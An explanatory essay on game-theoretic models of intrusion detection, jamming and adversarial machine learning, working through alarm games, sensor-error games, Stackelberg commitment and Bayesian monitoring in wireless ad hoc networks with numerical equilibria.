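# Game-theoretic models of intrusion detection, jamming and adversarial machine learning: what they capture and what they omit

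## The parts of a game model and the three security problems

Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose results depend on what several parties choose. Security researchers have used it to model contests between an attacker and a defender since at least 1983, when the engineer Tamer Başar published a model of a radio transmitter working against a jammer. Most of these models are non-cooperative games because nobody can enforce an agreement between an attacker and a defender. In such games, each player chooses for its own benefit and no agreement is binding. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, list intrusion detection, communications jamming and adversarial machine learning among the theory's applications.

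### An alert, a radio link and a classifier

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that watches a network or computer and raises alerts about suspicious activity. Innocent activity can also look suspicious. For example, a nightly backup moves a lot of data at an odd hour, as someone stealing data might. Investigating each alert takes time the organisation could spend on something else, so the operators must decide which alerts to respond to. If they respond to all of them, they will be overwhelmed by false alarms, but if they respond only to the most obvious ones, they will miss careful intruders.

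A jammer transmits interference to disrupt someone else's radio link. *Game Theory Meets Network Security and Privacy* (Manshaei, Zhu and colleagues, 2013) describes the jammer as transmitting while its victim is sending or receiving, which stops the victim from communicating. Some subtler jammers corrupt the short control messages that devices use to take turns, or reserve the channel for as long as the protocol permits, leaving little airtime for everyone else. The defender can spread its signal over a wide band or hop between frequencies. Both sides usually have limited power and must choose where to use it.

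A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. In an evasion attack, an opponent alters an input so that a trained classifier gets it wrong, as when a spammer misspells the words that a filter looks for. In a poisoning attack, the opponent alters the training data so that the resulting model is wrong, as when the spammer opens accounts and marks junk mail as wanted. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites altered images that made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes.

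The three settings share little technology, but in each one the defender chooses a rule (an alert threshold, a hopping pattern, a boundary between spam and legitimate mail) that an adversary can study and work around.

### Why ordinary optimisation fails

Suppose responding to an alert costs a firm 1 unit, whether or not there is an attack, and missing an attack costs 5. In last year's logs, an intruder was active in one period out of ten. At that rate, never responding costs 0.5 per period on average and always responding costs 1, so the firm should not respond. It should respond only when the probability of an attack is above one in five.

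That calculation works for disk failures, which do not depend on anyone's alarm policy. But an intruder who notices that nobody responds will attack in every period, and the firm's cost rises to 5. The firm updates its estimate and responds every time. The intruder then stops attacking, the logs record no more attacks, and at its next review the firm concludes that it should switch the alarm off. Each estimate is accurate when the firm makes it but becomes false once the firm acts on it, because the intruder reacts to the new policy.

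Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that many firms tuned their detection software using decision theory, which assumes that the configuration has no influence on what hackers do. They compared decision theory with game theory when hackers do respond, and found that the firm usually pays less with game theory, because decision theory tends to configure the system too heavily or too lightly. But when the two methods produce nearly the same configuration, decision theory costs the firm the same or less. Game theory also requires the hackers' payoffs, which are hard to estimate, whereas decision theory requires an attack probability, which is easier to obtain. The 2004 journal version, *Configuration of Detection Software*, extends the argument to fraud in finance, tax and auditing, and Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue (2008), in *Decision-Theoretic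 and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment*, apply it to the size of a firm's security budget.

Van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, disputed that decision theory was at fault. They replied that a careful analyst need not treat an opponent's action as a chance event with fixed odds. If the opponent moves second, sees what the defender has chosen and has a single best reply to each choice, the analyst can enter that reply in a decision tree with probability one, and the tree and the game give the same answer. On this view, the firm's mistake was using a fixed figure of one in ten, and a better model of the intruder would have corrected it.

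This seems right, but it helps less when the two sides move at the same time and the solution requires them to randomise. Each side's tree then contains the other side's probabilities, and the analyst has to keep adjusting both trees until they are consistent, which amounts to solving a game.

### What a game model has to specify

The players in a game model are usually one attacker and one defender. Each has an action set, the list or range of moves it can make in the model, such as raising an alarm or not, choosing one of forty channels, or transmitting at any power level up to ten watts. An attack that the modeller leaves out of the action set cannot happen in the model, however common it is in practice. A strategy is a rule for choosing among actions, such as "raise the alarm after five failed logins in a minute".

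A payoff is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for a player. Manshaei and colleagues define it as benefit minus cost. In jamming models, these are often measured in terms of energy and throughput, the rate at which data gets across. The information structure is what each player knows about the game, the current situation and past moves. Duration covers how long the game lasts and whether players move once, in rounds or continuously.

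In a survey of 24 articles on defensive deception, Pawlick and colleagues used several of these parts to compare security games: private information, actors, actions and duration. This let them separate techniques that people tend to lump together. Adding noise to one's own data and hiding that data among decoys differ in the actors, since only the decoys bring in anything from outside. A honeypot (a fake machine that lures intruders) and a campaign that misleads an intruder over many exchanges both plant a false belief, but they differ in duration.

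The same headings fit attacks on machine learning with almost no adjustment. Vassilev and colleagues classify those attacks by, among other things, the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs. A game theorist would call these the attacker's payoffs, action set, information and timing. Pawlick and colleagues' four headings do not include payoffs. Payoffs need separate attention because two games can match under all four headings and still lead to different defences if only one includes a penalty for false alarms.

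### The alarm game

A game with two players and two actions each is enough to show how a solution works. Collins, Xu and Brown (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, reprint one that they credit to a 2003 paper on intrusion detection by Tansu Alpcan and Tamer Başar. The defender either raises the alarm or does nothing, and the attacker either attacks or waits. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell. The numbers are illustrative and have no unit.

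| | Attack | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| No alarm | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |

The table uses the losses of the firm with the log book, 1 for any alarm and 5 for a missed attack, and adds the attacker's payoffs. An attacker gains 5 by getting through, loses 1 by meeting an alarm, and gets nothing by waiting.

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies that are all best responses to each other, so no player can gain by changing only its own. The game in the table has no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning strategies that involve no chance, because in every cell one player would do better by switching. If the alarm is on and the attacker attacks, the attacker would do better to wait. If the alarm is on and the attacker waits, the defender would do better to turn it off and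 avoid the loss from a needless alarm. If the alarm is off and the attacker waits, the attacker would do better to attack. If the alarm is off and the attacker attacks, the defender would do better to turn it on.

It does have one in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a rule that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Let the defender raise the alarm with probability *p*. Attacking then pays the attacker, on average,

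−1 × *p* + 5 × (1 − *p*) = 5 − 6*p*,

and waiting pays 0. If *p* is below 5/6 the attacker attacks for certain, and if *p* is above 5/6 it waits for certain; either certainty restarts the chase around the table. Only at *p* = 5/6 is the attacker willing to randomise.

Now suppose the attacker attacks with probability *q*. The defender's expected payoff is −1 from raising the alarm, whether or not there is an attack, and −5*q* from doing nothing. These are equal at *q* = 1/5, the same threshold at which the firm with the log book was indifferent between responding and not responding. So in equilibrium the defender raises the alarm with probability 5/6 and the attacker attacks with probability 1/5, giving average payoffs of −1 to the defender and 0 to the attacker. An attack happens without an alarm in only one round in thirty, on average. Four in five alarms are false, even though each player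 is responding optimally to the other.

Van Binsbergen and Marx point out that a decision maker gains nothing by randomising against nature. But in these security problems, the defender randomises because the attacker could exploit any predictable choice.

In equilibrium, each player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs rather than its own. If the cost of a missed attack doubles to 10, the defender still raises the alarm five times in six, but the attacker attacks one time in ten instead of one in five. If the attacker's gain rises from 5 to 9, the defender's alarm rate rises to nine in ten while the attacker still attacks one time in five. Van Binsbergen and Marx show the same pattern in a textbook game between a firm that may inspect and a worker who may shirk, where the worker's probability of shirking depends on the firm's cost of inspection.

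Collins and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the Nash equilibrium in security work because a defender who wants to use the equilibrium as a policy has to compute it beforehand. That requires knowing the attacker's payoffs, which the attacker has no reason to disclose. In classical game theory, by contrast, an equilibrium is usually a prediction of where players will settle after adjusting to one another, and no player has to compute it.

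The defender's choice is difficult because an alarm lowers its payoff. In a variant that Collins and colleagues present alongside the original, monitoring carries no penalty, so the defender gets 0 whenever it monitors. Monitoring is then a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any alternative whatever the attacker does. The defender can leave the monitor running and ignore the attacker's payoffs.

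### Letting the defender commit first

The costly alarm example becomes a Stackelberg game if we change only the order of play. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before choosing. Here the defender commits to an alarm probability, and the attacker learns that probability before choosing but still cannot foresee whether the alarm will sound in a given round.

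Collins and colleagues describe a general way to solve such games, which they trace to work by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm in 2006. For each action of the follower, the method finds the leader's best mix among those that make this action a best response, and then compares the results. The attacker is willing to attack when *p* is at most 5/6. If it attacks, the defender gets −5 + 4*p*, which is at most −5/3, at *p* = 5/6. The attacker is willing to wait when *p* is at least 5/6. If it waits, the defender gets −*p*, which is at most −5/6, also at *p* = 5/6. The defender does better when the attacker waits, so it commits to *p* = 5/6 and gets −5/6, compared with −1 when the two moved at once.

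At exactly 5/6 the attacker is indifferent, and the result assumes that it then waits. This assumption matters little, because the defender can commit to 0.84 instead, which makes waiting strictly better for the attacker and lowers the defender's payoff by less than a hundredth of a unit.

The defender raises the alarm five times in six in both games, and only the attacker's behaviour differs. When the players move simultaneously, the attacker cannot always wait in equilibrium, because the defender would then do better to switch the alarm off. A defender who has committed can't switch it off, so the attacker can always wait. The defender has to commit to a probability, though, because committing to raise the alarm every time gives it a payoff of −1, and committing never to raise it gives −5.

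*Game Theory Meets Network Security* (Zhu and Rass, 2018) defines a system as secure once an attacker does worse by attacking it than by leaving it alone, even if threats remain. In the alarm game, that point is *p* = 5/6.

The realistic order of play depends on the setting. Pawlick and colleagues note that cybersecurity models often make the defender the leader, on the assumption that attackers observe defences and react to them. Manshaei and colleagues reverse the roles when a jammer faces a passive radio user, so the jammer acts first and the user adapts. They prefer the Nash equilibrium when neither side dominates the decision. Choosing the wrong order can make the defender's calculated payoff wrong even if every number in the table is correct.

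### Zero-sum, Bayesian and stochastic games

In a zero-sum game, one player gains exactly what the other loses. The alarm game is not zero-sum, since a false alarm lowers the defender's payoff by 1 and gives the attacker nothing. Jamming is often closer to zero-sum. Manshaei and colleagues describe a model in which a radio user scores 1 for picking a free channel that the jammer has not picked, and 0 otherwise. If both sides choose uniformly at random among *n* free channels in a single round, the message gets through with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, or three quarters with four channels, and neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, which is called a saddle point in a two-player zero-sum game. Committing first does not change the payoffs here, because even a jammer who knows that the user picks uniformly among four channels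 hits the right one only a quarter of the time.

In a Bayesian game, a player is unsure of another player's type, such as malicious or honest, and assigns a probability to each possible type. If the game has several rounds, the player can use Bayes' rule to revise these probabilities after observing the other's actions. Manshaei and colleagues give the example of a wireless network in which each device is either selfish, trying to get throughput for little energy, or malicious, trying to disrupt the selfish devices. Each device's type is hidden from its neighbours.

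A stochastic game is played over time, and its state changes with the players' actions and with chance. The state might be a record of which computers an intruder controls. A patch or an exploit may fail, so actions affect the probabilities of the next state but don't determine it. A strategy has to give a mix of actions for each state, and players weigh present payoffs against later ones, which they often discount. The channel model is stochastic in its full form, because the set of free channels changes as licensed users come and go. It is also zero-sum. A model can belong to several categories because they describe different features of a game.

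### Unknown payoffs and unseen moves

A defender may not know what the attacker wants, or may not see what the attacker does, and the two problems are easy to confuse. Game theorists call information incomplete when players do not know one another's payoffs, and imperfect when they do not see one another's moves. The alarm game has complete but imperfect information, because both players know the whole table but neither sees the other's choice before making its own. A firm has the reverse problem when it logs every request a visitor makes but does not know whether the visitor is a spy or a badly written script.

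Even in the small game, a defender who is wrong about the payoffs can do worse than it expects. Suppose the defender commits to an alarm rate of 5/6, believing that a successful attack is worth 5 to the attacker, when it is really worth 9. Attacking now gives the attacker 2/3 on average, so it attacks every time, and the defender gets −5/3 instead of the −5/6 it expected. The defender's model is misspecified, which means that its assumptions about the opponent or the system are wrong.

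A defender who is unsure which kind of attacker it faces can do better by treating the problem as a Bayesian game. Suppose the attacker is either a thief, who gains 5 from a missed attack, or a prankster, who gains only 0.5. Either one loses 1 if the alarm sounds, and the defender loses 5 if it misses an attack by either. An alarm rate of 1/3 is enough to deter the prankster, but deterring the thief takes a rate of 5/6. If the defender commits to a rate first and an indifferent attacker waits, the lower rate gives the defender a smaller expected loss as long as the probability of a thief is below 15 per cent. Above that, the higher rate does.

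A defender may know what a thief would gain from a laptop without knowing whether the laptop has been compromised. A better sensor could help detect the compromise, but it would not reveal what the thief would do with the laptop. For each model they review, Collins and colleagues therefore record separately whether a player observes the other's action, the current state or the history of play, and whether it knows the other's payoffs. Many published models assume that players can see the state, but Collins and colleagues object that it is often hard in practice to tell whether a computer is compromised. Alpcan and Başar studied an alarm game in which a sensor that is sometimes wrong gives the defender a hint about the attacker's move.

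## An alarm with an unreliable sensor: the Alpcan-Başar intrusion game

In the alarm game, the defender chooses without any evidence of what the attacker is doing. Operators of real networks usually have some evidence, because their sensors raise alerts, but the alerts are often wrong. Tansu Alpcan and Tamer Başar added sensors to the game in two conference papers. The first, *A Game Theoretic Approach to Decision and Analysis in Network Intrusion Detection* (2003), proposed a simple warning system for administrators and a two-player game with dynamic information, in which the defender learns something about the attacker's move before making its own.

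Alpcan and Başar's later textbook, *Network Security* (2011), illustrates dynamic information with a defender who has two computers and one sensor. The sensor reliably reports attacks on the second computer but detects nothing on the first, so the defender needs one mixed strategy for when it reports an attack and another for when it doesn't.

The second conference paper, *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Intrusion Detection in Access Control Systems* (2004), allows for sensor errors. Alpcan and Başar represent the sensors as a third player that has no aims and moves at random.

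### The game with one sensor

The attacker moves first and either attacks or waits. The sensor then raises an alert with probability 2/3 if there is an attack and 1/3 if there is none. The defender sees whether there is an alert, but not what the attacker did, and either responds or does nothing. Hammar (2021), in a seminar presentation with the same title as the paper, gives the game tree with the payoffs below. Each row is one combination of the attacker's and sensor's moves, and the last two columns give the payoffs for each of the defender's choices, with the attacker's payoff first.

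| Attacker | Sensor | Defender responds | Defender does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Alert (2/3) | −5, 5 | 10, −15 |
| Attack | No alert (1/3) | −5, 5 | 10, −15 |
| Wait | Alert (1/3) | 5, −10 | 0, 0 |
| Wait | No alert (2/3) | 0, −5 | 0, 0 |

An attacker who waits still gains 5 if the defender responds to a false alert, presumably because the defender has wasted effort or disrupted its own service.

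No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. If the defender responds to every alert and to nothing else, the attacker's average payoff is 0 from attacking and 5/3 from waiting, so the attacker waits. The defender then does better by ignoring alerts, but that raises the attacker's payoff from attacking to 10.

To find the mixed equilibrium, let the attacker attack with probability *q*. An attack with an alert then has probability 2*q*/3, and a false alert has probability (1 − *q*)/3. Responding raises the defender's payoff by 20 if there is an attack, from −15 to 5, and lowers it by 10 if the alert is false. The defender is indifferent when

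20 × 2*q*/3 = 10 × (1 − *q*)/3,

which gives *q* = 1/5. At that rate, one alert in three comes from a real attack. When there is no alert, the probability of an attack is only 1/9. Responding without an alert would pay only if that probability were above 1/5, so the defender does nothing.

If the defender responds to an alert with probability *r*, the attacker's average payoff is 10 − 15 × 2*r*/3, or 10 − 10*r*, from attacking and 5*r*/3 from waiting. These are equal at *r* = 6/7, or about 0.86, the value Hammar obtained with a standard algorithm for two-player games. The average payoffs are −3 for the defender and 10/7 for the attacker. The defender does not respond to three attacks in seven, mostly because the sensor misses them.

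### Changing the sensor and the prize

Suppose the defender buys a better sensor, which raises an alert with probability 0.9 after an attack and 0.1 otherwise. The same two calculations give an attack rate of 1/19 and a response rate of 5/7. The defender's average loss falls from 3 to about 0.8. The defender now responds to a smaller share of alerts, because the sensor detects more attacks and a lower response rate is enough to make attacking unattractive.

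Two alerts in three are still false with the better sensor, because the attacker attacks less. The defender is willing to randomise after an alert only if the chance of a real attack is one in three, and that figure depends on its payoffs (20 against 10), not on the sensor's accuracy. An operator who judged the new sensor by its share of false alerts would see no improvement, although alerts would fall from 40 per cent of rounds to 14 per cent.

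With the old sensor, raising the attacker's payoff for a missed attack from 10 to 12 leaves the attack rate at 1/5 and raises the response rate to 12/13. As in the alarm game, changing the attacker's payoffs changes only the defender's probabilities, because each side's probabilities must keep the other indifferent between its options. Alpcan and Başar describe each player as trying to neutralise the other, in contrast to ordinary optimisation, where a player considers only its own preferences.

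In the 2004 game, however, raising the prize above 15 increases the attack rate. Responding to every alert then no longer deters the attacker, so the defender must also respond sometimes when there is no alert. With a prize of 20, it responds to every alert and to one in five rounds without an alert. The attack rate jumps to 1/3 because the defender must now be indifferent about responding when there is no alert, rather than when there is one, and the absence of an alert is weaker evidence of an attack.

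The textbook measures sensitivity in a simpler game without a sensor, where the defender monitors with probability

prize / (prize + penalty),

and the penalty is what the attacker loses if caught. With a penalty of 1, raising the prize from 1 to 2 moves the monitoring rate from 0.50 to 0.67, but raising it from 9 to 10 moves the rate only from 0.90 to 0.91. A mistake about the prize therefore matters most when the prize is small relative to the penalty. Alpcan and Başar add that the penalty itself can vary widely, since an intruder near the network risks more than someone running a script from another continent.

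### Attacks as quantities

A game tree soon becomes unmanageable when a network has many computers and many kinds of attack. In the second half of the 2004 paper, each player instead chooses how much of each kind of attack or defence to use, from zero upwards. Each player tries to minimise its total cost, which rises with the square of its own effort.

With one kind of attack and one defence, and round numbers for the constants, the costs are:

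attacker: *x*² − 2*x* + *kxy* + 2*y*

defender: *y*² − 2*y* − *kxy* + 2*x*

Here *x* is the amount of attack, *y* is the amount of defence, and *k* combines the sensor's accuracy with the value of detecting an attack. Setting the derivative of each player's objective with respect to its own choice to zero gives the best responses, *x* = 1 − *ky*/2 and *y* = 1 + *kx*/2, where neither can fall below zero. The attacker attacks less as defence increases, and the defender defends more as attacks increase. If *k* = 0, both choose 1. If *k* = 1, the attacker chooses 0.4 and the defender 1.2. If *k* = 2, the attacker stops attacking, but the defender still chooses 1.

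Alpcan and Başar proved that the general game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which neither player randomises. Hammar reconstructs the proof from two theorems that J. B. Rosen published in 1965. The existence theorem requires a closed, bounded and convex set of actions, and costs that are continuous and strictly convex (bowl-shaped) in a player's own action. The amounts in this game have no upper limit, but very large ones raise a player's cost so much that neither player would choose them, so the theorem still applies.

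To prove uniqueness, Rosen's method differentiates each player's cost by that player's own action, then differentiates the results by every player's action. In the small example, this gives a matrix with 2 and 2 on the diagonal and −*k* and *k* off it. Adding the matrix to its transpose cancels the off-diagonal terms and leaves 4s on the diagonal, so the sum is positive definite, as the theorem requires. The terms cancel because the model assumes that detection benefits the defender exactly as much as it hurts the attacker. But a firm that catches an intruder beyond the reach of the police may gain a good deal while the intruder loses almost nothing. The off-diagonal terms then don't cancel, although Rosen's condition can still hold if the difference is small.

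Hammar asks whether cyber attacks are continuous. Some nearly are, since an attacker can make ten password guesses an hour or ten thousand, and can scan a network slowly or quickly. Alpcan and Başar's textbook describes attacks as having an "intensity". But a stolen password either works or doesn't, and half an exploit achieves nothing. Squared costs are also doubtful for automated attacks, since doubling the number of messages from a network of hijacked computers costs much less than four times as much. And a defender spends 1 when there is no attack because the cost formula includes a benefit from defence even then. The continuous version is easier to solve, but the game tree corresponds more closely to decisions an operator makes.

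### Choosing the sensor's settings

Both versions take the sensor's error rates as fixed, but an operator can usually make a detector more sensitive and accept more false alerts. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan built their comparison of game theory with decision theory around this choice.

Their model shows why using game theory usually costs a firm less and why the two methods need different inputs. In the version from *Configuration of Detection Software*, which van Binsbergen and Marx restate, a firm chooses a detection rate, which brings with it a certain rate of false positives. The firm also decides how often to investigate when the software signals a fraud and when it doesn't. The user then decides whether to commit fraud.

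Suppose a fraud is worth 6 to the user, the penalty if caught is 10, and the firm investigates every signal and nothing else. Fraud stops being profitable once the software detects 60 per cent of frauds. At a lower detection rate the user still gains from fraud, while a higher rate adds false positives without deterring more fraud. The firm can calculate this threshold from the user's gain and penalty, without knowing how common fraud has been.

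A firm using decision theory takes the past fraud rate from its records and weighs the damage from a fraud against the cost of an investigation. If the resulting detection rate is 50 per cent, fraud is still profitable, while at 80 per cent the firm investigates too many innocent people. If the rate happens to be close to 60 per cent, the firm has found a good setting without estimating anything about the user's motives.

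Van Binsbergen and Marx found a flaw in the derivation. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan had looked for the cheapest setting that makes fraud strictly unprofitable, but no such setting exists, because the firm can always save money by moving a little closer to 60 per cent. The equilibrium is at exactly 60 per cent, where the user is indifferent and commits no fraud. The correction hardly changes the practical advice.

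### Unequal targets

A defender with many computers must also decide which ones to monitor. *A Game Theoretical Framework on Intrusion Detection in Heterogeneous Networks* (Chen and Leneutre, 2009) models this decision for targets of unequal value. If an attack goes undetected, the attacker gains the target's value and the defender loses the same amount. Detection reverses the gain and loss. Attacking, monitoring and false alarms also reduce the players' payoffs in proportion to the target's value.

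Suppose three servers are worth 10, 6 and 1, the defender can watch one at a time, watching detects three-quarters of attacks on that server, and all other costs are zero. The attacker's expected payoff from attacking a server worth *W* is *W*(1 − 1.5*m*), where *m* is the probability that the defender is watching it. The defender should watch the first server 54 per cent of the time and the second 46 per cent, which makes an attack on either worth 1.875. The third is worth only 1 to the attacker even when nobody watches it, so the attacker ignores it and the defender doesn't need to watch it. Chen and Leneutre call the targets worth attacking the "sensible target set".

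The attacker chooses the server worth 10 with probability 3/8 and the server worth 6 with probability 5/8. It attacks the less valuable server more often because it has to leave the defender indifferent about which one to check.

Chen and Leneutre simulated two networks with ten targets each. With accurate detection and low costs, as in a military network, the sensible set contained six targets. With poorer detection and higher costs, as in an airport's wireless network, it contained four. They also tested 300 random ways of dividing the monitoring against an attacker who always chose its best response, and none did better for the defender than the equilibrium.

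They also let the defender misjudge its sensor's detection and false-alarm rates. A 25 per cent error in the detection rate changed the players' payoffs by between 5 and 11 per cent, while errors in the false-alarm rate had a negligible effect. This is because, in equilibrium, the defender sets its monitoring to balance the attacker's payoffs, which depend on the chance of detection and not on false alarms.

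More monitoring capacity helps only until the defender can cover every target often enough to reduce the attacker's equilibrium payoff to zero. In the simulations, this took at least six monitoring devices in the first network and fifteen in the second, where the best arrangement had two devices watch each target together.

All these results assume the targets' values are independent. Chen and Leneutre defend the assumption for networks without a hierarchy, where each device operates on its own. In an office network, the server worth 1 may store a password for the server worth 10. A defender who followed the rule above would still leave the server worth 1 unwatched.

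### Objections and replies

Hammar questions whether the payoffs are realistic, since the equilibrium depends heavily on them. Alpcan and Başar reply in the textbook that only relative values matter. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the equilibrium unchanged, so an analyst can work in euros or in hours of lost work. They suggest expert opinion or machine learning as sources for the values. The defender still has the harder problem of knowing how an unknown attacker weighs a success against being caught, which is the ratio that changed when the prize rose from 10 to 12.

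Another objection is that a network faces many attackers with different aims. Alpcan and Başar call their single attacker "metaphorical" and argue that defenders often know too little to tell one kind of attacker from another. A defender who knows more can set up a game against each type and combine these games into a single Bayesian game.

Attackers may also be irrational, and in the 2004 game this can hurt a defender who plays its equilibrium strategy. The textbook's assurance that such a defender can't be hurt by the attacker's departures from equilibrium holds only for zero-sum games, and this game is not zero-sum. A defender who responds to six alerts in seven loses 3 per round on average in equilibrium, but about 3.6 against an attacker who attacks every time. A rational attacker could also do this, since attacking and waiting give it the same expected payoff.

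The game tree also covers only one round, whereas an intrusion usually has several stages, such as scanning the network, gaining access and stealing data. Alpcan and Başar acknowledge that their textbook games compress these stages into a single action. However, the 2004 paper goes on to study repeated play and sensors whose behaviour changes over time. Manshaei and colleagues describe a later game by the same two researchers in which the system's state changes and the players see each other's moves only partly and indirectly. In Hammar and Stadler's *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023), simulated attackers and defenders learn their strategies by playing each other.

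The one-round game also has no rule for revising the payoffs or error rates as evidence arrives. Manshaei and colleagues point to learning methods that improve a strategy from the results of past rounds, without knowing in advance how likely each action is to change the system's state. But the defender must observe those results, and an undetected attack may leave nothing to learn from.

The evidence for these models is also thin. *A Survey on Game-Theoretic Approaches for Intrusion Detection and Response Optimization* criticises the field's assumptions and methods of validation. Chen and Leneutre described earlier work as mainly theoretical and highly abstract, but in their simulations the attacker always chose the response with the highest payoff. Simulations of this kind can check the calculations but cannot show whether real intruders behave that way.

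## An attacker of unknown type in an ad hoc wireless network

An ad hoc wireless network has no base station. Its devices, called nodes, relay one another's messages, so each node depends on its neighbours. A node doesn't know whether a neighbour is malicious, whereas the defender in Alpcan and Başar's game knows that there is an attacker and has to guess whether it is attacking. The node can run an intrusion detection system to find out, but that drains its battery. Liu, Comaniciu and Man (2006) model this problem as a Bayesian game between two neighbouring nodes in *A Bayesian game approach for intrusion detection in wireless ad hoc networks*.

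### The payoffs

The neighbour is either malicious or regular, and only the neighbour knows which. The defender assigns a prior probability *μ* to the neighbour being malicious. A malicious neighbour either attacks or waits, while a regular one never attacks. The defender chooses at the same time whether to monitor.

The asset at stake is worth *w*. The attacker spends *c* on an attack, and the defender spends *m* on monitoring. Monitoring detects an attack with probability *d* and raises a false alarm with probability *f* when there is no attack. The neighbour's payoff comes first in each cell.

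| Neighbour | Defender monitors | Defender doesn't monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, attacks | (1 − 2*d*)*w* − *c*, (2*d* − 1)*w* − *m* | *w* − *c*, −*w* |
| Malicious, waits | 0, −*fw* − *m* | 0, 0 |
| Regular | 0, −*fw* − *m* | 0, 0 |

As in Chen and Leneutre's game, detecting an attack reverses the players' gain and loss. Liu and colleagues also set the defender's loss from a false alarm at the full *w*. That seems high for many networks, since a node that wrongly cuts off an honest neighbour loses a relay, not the asset.

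For example, let *w* = 10, *c* = 1, *m* = 1, *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1. A malicious node that attacks then gets 9 if the defender is not monitoring and −9 if it is. The defender gets 7 if it monitors during an attack, −10 if it doesn't, and −2 if it monitors when there is no attack.

### Two kinds of equilibrium

Suppose a malicious neighbour always attacks, so that the probability of an attack is *μ*. Monitoring raises the defender's payoff by 2*dw* − *m* if there is an attack and lowers it by *fw* + *m* if there isn't. The two effects balance when the prior is

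*μ*\* = (*fw* + *m*) / ((2*d* + *f*)*w*),

which is 2/19, or about 0.105, in the numerical case.

Below this threshold, the defender never monitors and a malicious neighbour always attacks. With a prior of 0.05, the defender loses 0.5 per round on average. Monitoring would increase the loss to 1.55, mostly from watching honest neighbours. The defender therefore has no reason to change its policy, even though a malicious neighbour gains 9 in every round.

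Above the threshold, a malicious node that always attacked would prompt the defender to monitor all the time, which would make attacking unprofitable. Both sides therefore randomise. The malicious node attacks with probability *μ*\*/*μ* and the defender monitors with probability (*w* − *c*)/(2*dw*). Each probability leaves the other side indifferent between its two actions. With a prior of 0.2, a malicious node attacks in 10 out of 19 rounds on average and the defender monitors half the time. The malicious node's average payoff is 0 and the defender loses about 1.05.

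The monitoring rate doesn't depend on the prior once the prior is above the threshold. A defender who is almost certain that its neighbour is malicious still monitors half the time, because a malicious node under more suspicion attacks less often, which keeps the overall probability of an attack at 2/19. But near the threshold, raising the prior from 0.10 to 0.11 moves the defender from never monitoring to monitoring half the time.

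This second equilibrium requires a reasonably good detector. If monitoring detected only 40 per cent of attacks, the malicious node's average payoff from attacking would still be 1 while the defender was monitoring. The node would then attack in every round, and a sufficiently suspicious defender would monitor in every round.

The threshold also depends on the battery. If the monitoring cost rises from 1 to 3 as the battery runs down, the threshold doubles to 4/19, and the defender stops monitoring a neighbour that it believes is malicious with probability 0.2. To calculate the threshold, the defender has to express energy and the value of its data in the same unit. Comaniciu's *On Energy-Security Tradeoffs and Cooperation for Wireless Ad Hoc Networks* approximates the energy used from the detection algorithm's computational complexity and the amount of data it processes, but someone still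 has to decide how much battery life a stolen file is worth.

### Learning about the neighbour

In the multi-stage version, the defender revises its prior after each round. Liu, Comaniciu and Man's journal article *Modelling misbehaviour in ad hoc networks* (2006) describes how the revised belief affects the equilibrium of the next round's game. It also covers the case where the defender knows its neighbour's type.

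The defender needs evidence to learn from even when its main detector is off. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid system in which a lightweight monitor estimates what the neighbour is doing and a heavyweight monitor serves as a last resort.

Suppose the light monitor raises an alert in 60 per cent of rounds with an attack and 20 per cent of rounds without one, and uses negligible resources. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the neighbour is malicious by the probability of the observation if the neighbour is malicious, divided by its probability if the neighbour is regular. At a prior of 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19, a malicious node always attacks, so an alert multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.2, or 3. The belief rises to 3/22, or about 0.14, which is above the threshold, and the defender starts using the heavy monitor in half the rounds. If there is no alert, the odds are instead multiplied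 by 0.4/0.8, and the belief falls from 0.05 to about 0.03.

An honest neighbour sets off the light monitor in one round out of five. Each quiet round halves the odds that the neighbour is malicious, so four quiet rounds more than cancel one false alert. The defender therefore seldom runs the heavy monitor on honest neighbours, which is how the hybrid saves energy. Liu and colleagues found that the dynamic game produced energy-efficient monitoring strategies and improved the hybrid system's overall detection power.

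The defender learns more slowly as its suspicion grows, because a malicious node then attacks less often and behaves more like a regular one. When the defender's belief that the node is malicious is 0.14, a malicious node attacks in about 77 per cent of rounds, and an alert multiplies the odds that the node is malicious by about 2.5. At a belief of 0.5, it attacks in only 21 per cent of rounds, and an alert multiplies the odds by about 1.4.

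These figures come from solving each round as a separate game with the updated belief. A malicious node that plans ahead may sometimes do better by skipping an attack to keep the defender's belief below the threshold, since it gets 9 per round below the threshold and zero on average above it.

### Mistakes in acting and observing

The update above requires the defender to know its light monitor's error rates. Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar (2010), in *Security Games with Decision and Observation Errors*, study players who make mistakes and may not know how often. Their game has no types. An attacker and a defender play repeatedly without knowing each other's payoffs, and learn by fictitious play, in which each counts the other's past moves and responds to the observed frequencies. The response is slightly randomised so that it changes smoothly with these frequencies.

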